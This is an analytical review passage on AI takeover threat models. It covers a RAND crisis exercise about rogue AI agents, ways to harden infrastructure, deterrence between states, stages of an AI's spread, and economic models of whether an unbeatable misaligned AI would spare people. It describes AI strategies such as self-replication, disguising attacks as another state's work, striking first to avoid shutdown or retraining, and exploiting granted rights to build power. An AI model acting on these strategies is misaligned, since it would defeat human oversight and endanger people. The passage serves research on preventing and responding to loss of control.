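RAND has also studied how officials might choose between such measures in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from the spring of 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All of them played the senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

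In the first half of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack had turned vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure against people, killing 26 in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported in other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. The participants had to decide how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. The second half was set a week later. Investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled, which were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The participants then had to reconsider their advice.

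Their answers depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation, perhaps over Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so blaming the wrong attacker early on could rule out the right response later. A hostile AI could exploit this by making its attack look like the work of a foreign state.

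The exercise gave participants the answer after a week. OpenAI took slightly longer to link its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, even though it could search its own records. An agency investigating an AI of unknown origin would probably need even longer.

Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. Officials did not know which systems were most vulnerable, private companies owned many of them, and some of the robots came from abroad. An AI that had infiltrated the telephone network could disrupt the response, so one group wanted secure communications that did not depend on that network.

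The exercise is good evidence about which decisions officials would find difficult, but much weaker evidence about whether their plans would work, because nobody played the AI and tried to defeat the plans.

Some of the gaps would be fairly cheap to fill in advance. Participants wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a plan for what to tell the public. They disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspicious machines, since the recovery might depend on some of them. Somani and colleagues recommend regular emergency drills, mandatory incident reporting, and protection for employees who reveal risks. They also want governments and developers to agree on what counts as a loss of control. With that agreement, an operator could follow a rule during an emergency instead of first having to persuade others to act.

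### Hardening the targets

People can also protect the things that an AI would attack. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think reliable safeguards against a superintelligence might be possible, because it would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. In their example, an AI tries to intercept a secret message, and they add protections as the imagined AI becomes more capable, ending with a one-time pad. The sender combines each letter of the message with a random letter from a secret key used only once. The resulting text is equally consistent with every possible message of the same length, so even unlimited intelligence could not recover the original from the text alone.

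The guarantee holds only while the message is in transit. An AI could still steal the key, or persuade someone who had read the message to reveal it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that many of the safeguards RAND recommends have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet reached computers that were isolated from the outside world, and manipulating people can defeat both encryption and a shielded room. The essay also argues that there would probably not be time to test and improve defences if AI advanced quickly. Defenders would have to protect an enormous number of things, including weapons, water supplies, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars, and none of these safeguards would help against a weapon based on new science.

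Hardening is still worth trying, according to the same essay, because it would work against a dangerous AI from any source. A well-protected water system is harder for any AI to poison, whereas making one company's model safe doesn't protect against a model that somebody else releases or deliberately misuses.

Imperfect defences may also do more to prevent takeover than to prevent mass harm. Suppose an AI attacks 20 dangerous sites and has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaching each one. It would have about an 88 per cent chance of breaching at least one site, but less than a one in 100,000 chance of breaching ten or more. If one breach could kill a million people but a takeover required ten, the defences would almost eliminate the risk of takeover but do little to prevent mass deaths. This depends on the sites having different weaknesses. If they all ran the same faulty software,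 the AI could breach every site by finding one flaw.

### Threats between rival states

Governments might avoid the problem if they could deter each other from racing to build a superintelligence. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw a rival approaching a decisive lead would sabotage the rival's AI project. Each side would know this and hold back. The idea is modelled on nuclear deterrence, and its targets are governments and companies, so it would be no use against an AI that had already escaped.

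*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds the proposal useful for discussion but not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest against a plan to destroy a whole industry, since a cyberattack on one training run would be much easier, though it might only cause a delay. Each country would also need reliable knowledge of the other's progress before it risked a war. This objection is harder to answer, because a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imagined one.

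*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States instead concentrate on resilience, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. Unlike MAIM, this does not require knowing how far a rival has got. It also would not slow the race down.

### Telling which stage has passed

A countermeasure that works at one stage may be useless or needlessly destructive at another. The stages below describe how far an AI has spread and how much it still depends on people.

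| Stage | Suitable measures | Sign that the stage has passed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI runs only on its developer's machines | Isolation, tripwires and shutdown | Someone finds a copy of the AI on an outside machine |
| It has copies elsewhere, but people can find and remove them | Cutting power or network access to particular sites, and searching for copies | New copies appear faster than people remove the old ones |
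| It has spread widely but needs people to supply power and repairs | Coordinated network shutdowns, counter-AI and cutting off its power | Its machines keep running and being repaired after people stop helping |
| It can maintain itself | Protecting people and whatever infrastructure they still control, and attacking its supplies where possible | |

People could easily misjudge the second stage, because they can count only the copies they find. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake, and their method might help. Suppose that one team finds 40 copies, and a second team, searching independently, finds 30. If 12 copies are on both lists, the estimated total is

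(40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

The teams have found 58 different copies between them, so about 42 are still missing. If some copies are hidden too well for either team to find, the true number is higher. An estimate that keeps rising despite removals would suggest that local shutdowns are no longer enough.

Dependence on AI is easier to measure, and people can measure it before an emergency. The operators of a power station or hospital could run it for a day without AI and record what goes wrong. If they consider even an hour too dangerous to try, they have probably lost the option of switching the AI off quickly in a crisis.

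## Whether an AI too strong to punish would still have reason to spare people

If every countermeasure failed, people would be living beside an AI that they could neither stop nor hurt. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that such an AI would not necessarily kill them or take everything they had. He accepts that the AI is misaligned, wants resources and is far stronger than people, and then asks what it would gain by robbing them. Economists have studied why some kings and bandits, though much stronger than the people they lived off, took less than they could.

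### A thief that people can punish

Thompson starts with an easier case, in which people can still punish the AI. The AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc that people own. It moves first, either buying the zinc or stealing it. If it steals the zinc, people decide whether to take it back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity.

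| The AI's move | People's move | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the zinc | None needed | *e* | *g* |
| Steals it | Do nothing | *s* | −*h* |
| Steals it | Punish the AI | −*p* | −*c* |

The AI does best by stealing without punishment and worst by stealing and being caught, so *s* > *e* > −*p*. People do best when the AI buys.

We solve the game by starting with people's decision, because the AI can predict it. After a theft, people lose *h* if they do nothing and *c* if they punish. If *c* is smaller than *h*, they will punish, so the AI buys the zinc. If *c* is larger, they will let the theft go, so the AI steals. For example, people who would lose 10 by doing nothing will punish if punishing means losing 4, but not if it means losing 30.

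An AI therefore obeys the law only while punishing it is worth the effort. In a single encounter, a superintelligence that could undo any punishment would always gain by stealing. Thompson then looks at three situations in which it might still refrain.

### When theft reduces later income

In one scenario, several equally strong AIs each control their own territory. If the local AI takes everything, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The local AI may therefore prefer to "skim", taking little enough that people stay.

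Moving to a rival AI would help people only if the rival took less from them. Thompson suggests that it might have less use for zinc, or be more benevolent. If all the AIs were equally greedy, people would gain nothing by moving. They also could not take their mines and farmland with them, and the AIs might agree not to compete.

Thompson next considers a case in which one AI has no rivals and people cannot escape it. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, Thompson argues that a ruler who expects to stay in power has an interest in what the subjects will produce later. If the ruler takes everything, the subjects have no reason to produce a surplus again, so a moderate tax may bring in more over time.

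As an illustration, suppose that people produce 100 units per period. The AI can take 40 every period and leave people willing to work, or take all 100 once, after which production ends. Let *d* be the weight the AI gives the next period relative to this one. The tax is then worth

40 + 40*d* + 40*d*² + … = 40/(1 − *d*).

This is more than 100 when *d* is greater than 0.6. At 0.9 the tax is worth 400, four times as much as the single theft.

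Thompson's general condition allows for some production after the theft. Let *s* be what the AI gets by taking everything, *t* the tax per period, and *r* what it can still take in each later period after a theft. The AI prefers the tax when

*d* ≥ (*s* − *t*)/(*s* − *r*).

If people in the example kept producing 20 a period and the AI took all of it, *d* would have to be at least 0.75. The more completely a theft would ruin production, the safer people are.

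Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But *d* also depends on whether the AI expects to remain in charge. If it has an even chance of losing its territory before the next period, *d* cannot be above 0.5, and the AI in the example takes everything. Rivals therefore give people somewhere to go but can also make them less safe, for much the same reason that rivals can prompt early attacks.

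Growth has a similar effect. An AI that could invest stolen zinc in new factories, and so increase its resources by more than 67 per cent per period, would do better to take all 100 at once, even if it expected to exist forever. Thompson's model leaves out this kind of investment, which matters a great deal if AI makes industry grow very quickly.

The model suggests a problem with giving AIs short-term preferences, which some researchers want to do so that AIs have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would be the kind that takes everything.

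### Payment in advance

In the third situation, an AI has no long-term stake in people, perhaps because many AIs weakly control the same territory and each expects only one chance to take anything. Here Thompson borrows from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

People now move first. If they produced a surplus, the AI would steal it, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can take what little they have, ignore them and look for zinc elsewhere, or pay now for zinc that they will make later. People keep their side of the deal because otherwise the AI would take their few remaining goods.

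Suppose that ignoring people is worth 40 to the AI and buying the zinc is worth 50 once it arrives. The AI pays in advance if it values the later delivery at 80 per cent or more of an immediate one. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone and they stay poor.

The argument depends on there being nothing worth stealing yet, but zinc ore is already in the ground, and an AI with mining machines could dig it up without waiting for anyone. The AI might also force people to work by threatening to kill them. Thompson considers slavery and replies that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised output. But an AI with no lasting stake would have little reason to look after its workers.

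### What the worst outcome requires

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold together:

1. People cannot impose credible sanctions.
2. They have no exit, such as a rival AI to move to.
3. The AI is short-sighted.

If any one of these fails, the AI does better by leaving people something.

But an AI that taxed people forever would still have taken over. The model is mostly about how much an unbeatable AI would take, so it gives us more reason to hope that people would survive than that they would stay free.

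### Whether the AI would need human work

The tax is worth collecting only if the AI wants what people make. In a footnote, Thompson answers mainly by appealing to comparative advantage, the idea that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Alice could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but she would lose $500 in earnings by doing it herself, so she hires Betty. A superintelligence might likewise hire people to maintain its computers while it worked on something it valued more.

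Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think that whether such an AI would have reason to spare people depends on what it is short of. People don't need computer chips to survive, so an AI short of chips could reserve its supply for its most valuable work and pay people to do the rest. An AI short of energy would instead gain by taking people's power supply and letting them starve, because it could do the same work with less energy than they need.

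Even when trade is worthwhile, the pay may be too low to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage describes who should do which task but doesn't guarantee anyone a sufficient income, and it cites the decline in the number of horses. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people, unlike horses, can specialise, trade with AIs and find new ways to work alongside machines. It also predicts that people will control the wealth AI creates, but they would not control it if an AI had already defeated them.

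The economist Noah Smith, whom Salib and Goldstein cite to argue that human work will last, accepts that AI could make energy so expensive that people could not afford food. In a passage quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, he expects most governments to prevent this by limiting AI's energy use or taxing its owners. No government could impose such limits or taxes on an AI too strong to punish. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade only if people already have some other protection. Without that protection, the resources people use are worth more to the AI than trade with them.

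The earlier illustration can include this possibility. Suppose that machines using the same land and energy would bring the AI 70 per period instead of the 40 it takes in tax, and that replacing the people would cost it 150 once. If its only choices are to tax people or replace them, the extra 30 per period is worth

30/(1 − *d*).

This is 100 at *d* = 0.7, so the AI keeps the people, and 300 at *d* = 0.9, so the AI replaces them. A more patient AI is therefore more dangerous here, whereas patience protects people in Thompson's model.

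Thompson's conclusion briefly considers an AI that does not rely on human inputs. Thompson argues that such an AI would have little reason to steal, but that its pollution might still harm people. They could try to bribe it to stop, and would be willing to pay more the greater the harm. But they might have nothing to pay with, since the AI already has what it needs.

Thompson's footnote is about an AI that wants people's work, and the conclusion is about one that doesn't want what they own. But an AI might have no use for human workers and still want people's land, metal and energy. Thompson does not model this case, which is probably the most dangerous. Greenblatt thinks an AI would give up very little by sparing people, so they could still survive if it cared about them slightly, but its self-interest would no longer protect them.

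### Fear of losing control

The economist Joshua Gans proposes a reason for restraint that does not depend on people being useful. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes an AI that makes paperclips and could seize the world's resources by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. But if people cannot control a more powerful AI, the paperclip AI may not be able to either, so it leaves the second AI switched off.

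In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, Gans applies the same reasoning to upgrades. An AI that plans to improve itself has to consider whether the new version will compete with it. It might stop improving itself, or it might try to solve the control problem first. Either would give people more time.

The main objection is that a superintelligence may be much better than people at controlling what it builds. Thompson assumes this when setting Gans's argument aside. The AI might also add computers or run more copies of itself without changing its goals. And it would not need to be certain that a new helper would be loyal. Suppose its present position is worth 1, a loyal power-seeking helper would raise this to 20, and a disloyal one would reduce it to 0. The AI should switch the helper on if the chance of loyalty is above 5 per cent. Gans's argument therefore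 gives a better reason to think an AI might not become unbeatable than to think an unbeatable one would spare people.

Gans also doubts that a superintelligence would bother to kill people. A war would be wasteful, most of the universe's resources are elsewhere, and a patient AI might keep the Earth intact until it knew what it needed. But an AI that starts on Earth would need local metal and energy to reach the rest of the universe. Gans accepts that it might find a way to control people without killing them.

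### Property and contracts for AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law before an AI becomes unbeatable. AI systems are now their developers' property, and a company has good reason to switch off or retrain one whose goals differ from the company's. A capable AI would expect this and have little to lose by attacking. People would expect the attack, so each side would have a reason to strike first.

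In one model of conflict between humans and AIs, each side gets 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. The proposed solution is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damage, so that the two sides can trade. If a trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack.

This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required, but this is true only for a very patient trader. If each trade counts *d* times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. Trade would therefore have to be very frequent to keep the peace. With one trade a year, almost nobody would be patient enough, but with 1,000 a year, a trader would only need to value next year about 55 per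 cent as much as this one.

An AI would also need to trust people, because attacking is still the best choice for a side that expects to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would signal that people meant to cooperate. An AI with property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, since any of these could upset the balance of power. Some experts worry that rights would outlaw an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already resolves conflicts between human rights, and could weigh an AI's rights against safety in a similar way.

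The main objection is that legal rights would not restrain an AI that no longer had anything to fear or gain from people. Salib and Goldstein accept this, writing of such an AI, "We are dead either way." In their example of a war, fighting would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would do better by sharing everything peacefully. An AI certain to win could expect 80 per cent, so it might still let people keep up to 20 per cent to avoid the damage. If it could win without any damage, people would have nothing left to bargain with.

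Rights could help an AI become too strong to punish. A commenter on the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which introduced an earlier version of the paper, argues that an AI might use the peace to gather resources and then stop respecting human property. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the conflict would probably come sooner, so in the worst case rights delay it. A delay is useful only if people gain more from it than the AI does. Salib and Goldstein also want to make the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous.

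The commenter also expects companies to produce new AI workers so cheaply that people soon have no comparative advantage left. In reply, one of the paper's authors concedes that "we may be doomed" if covering the Earth with solar panels is the AI's cheapest source of power. If both sides could see that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they would have reason to fight immediately. Salib accepts this in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), and says the proposal works only if both sides believe trade could continue indefinitely.

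*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs ownership of their own weights and computers. It argues that a superintelligence would have another reason to keep such an agreement, because the agreement would protect AIs from each other as well as from people. This might restrain several AIs of similar strength, but they could get the same protection from an agreement that left people out.
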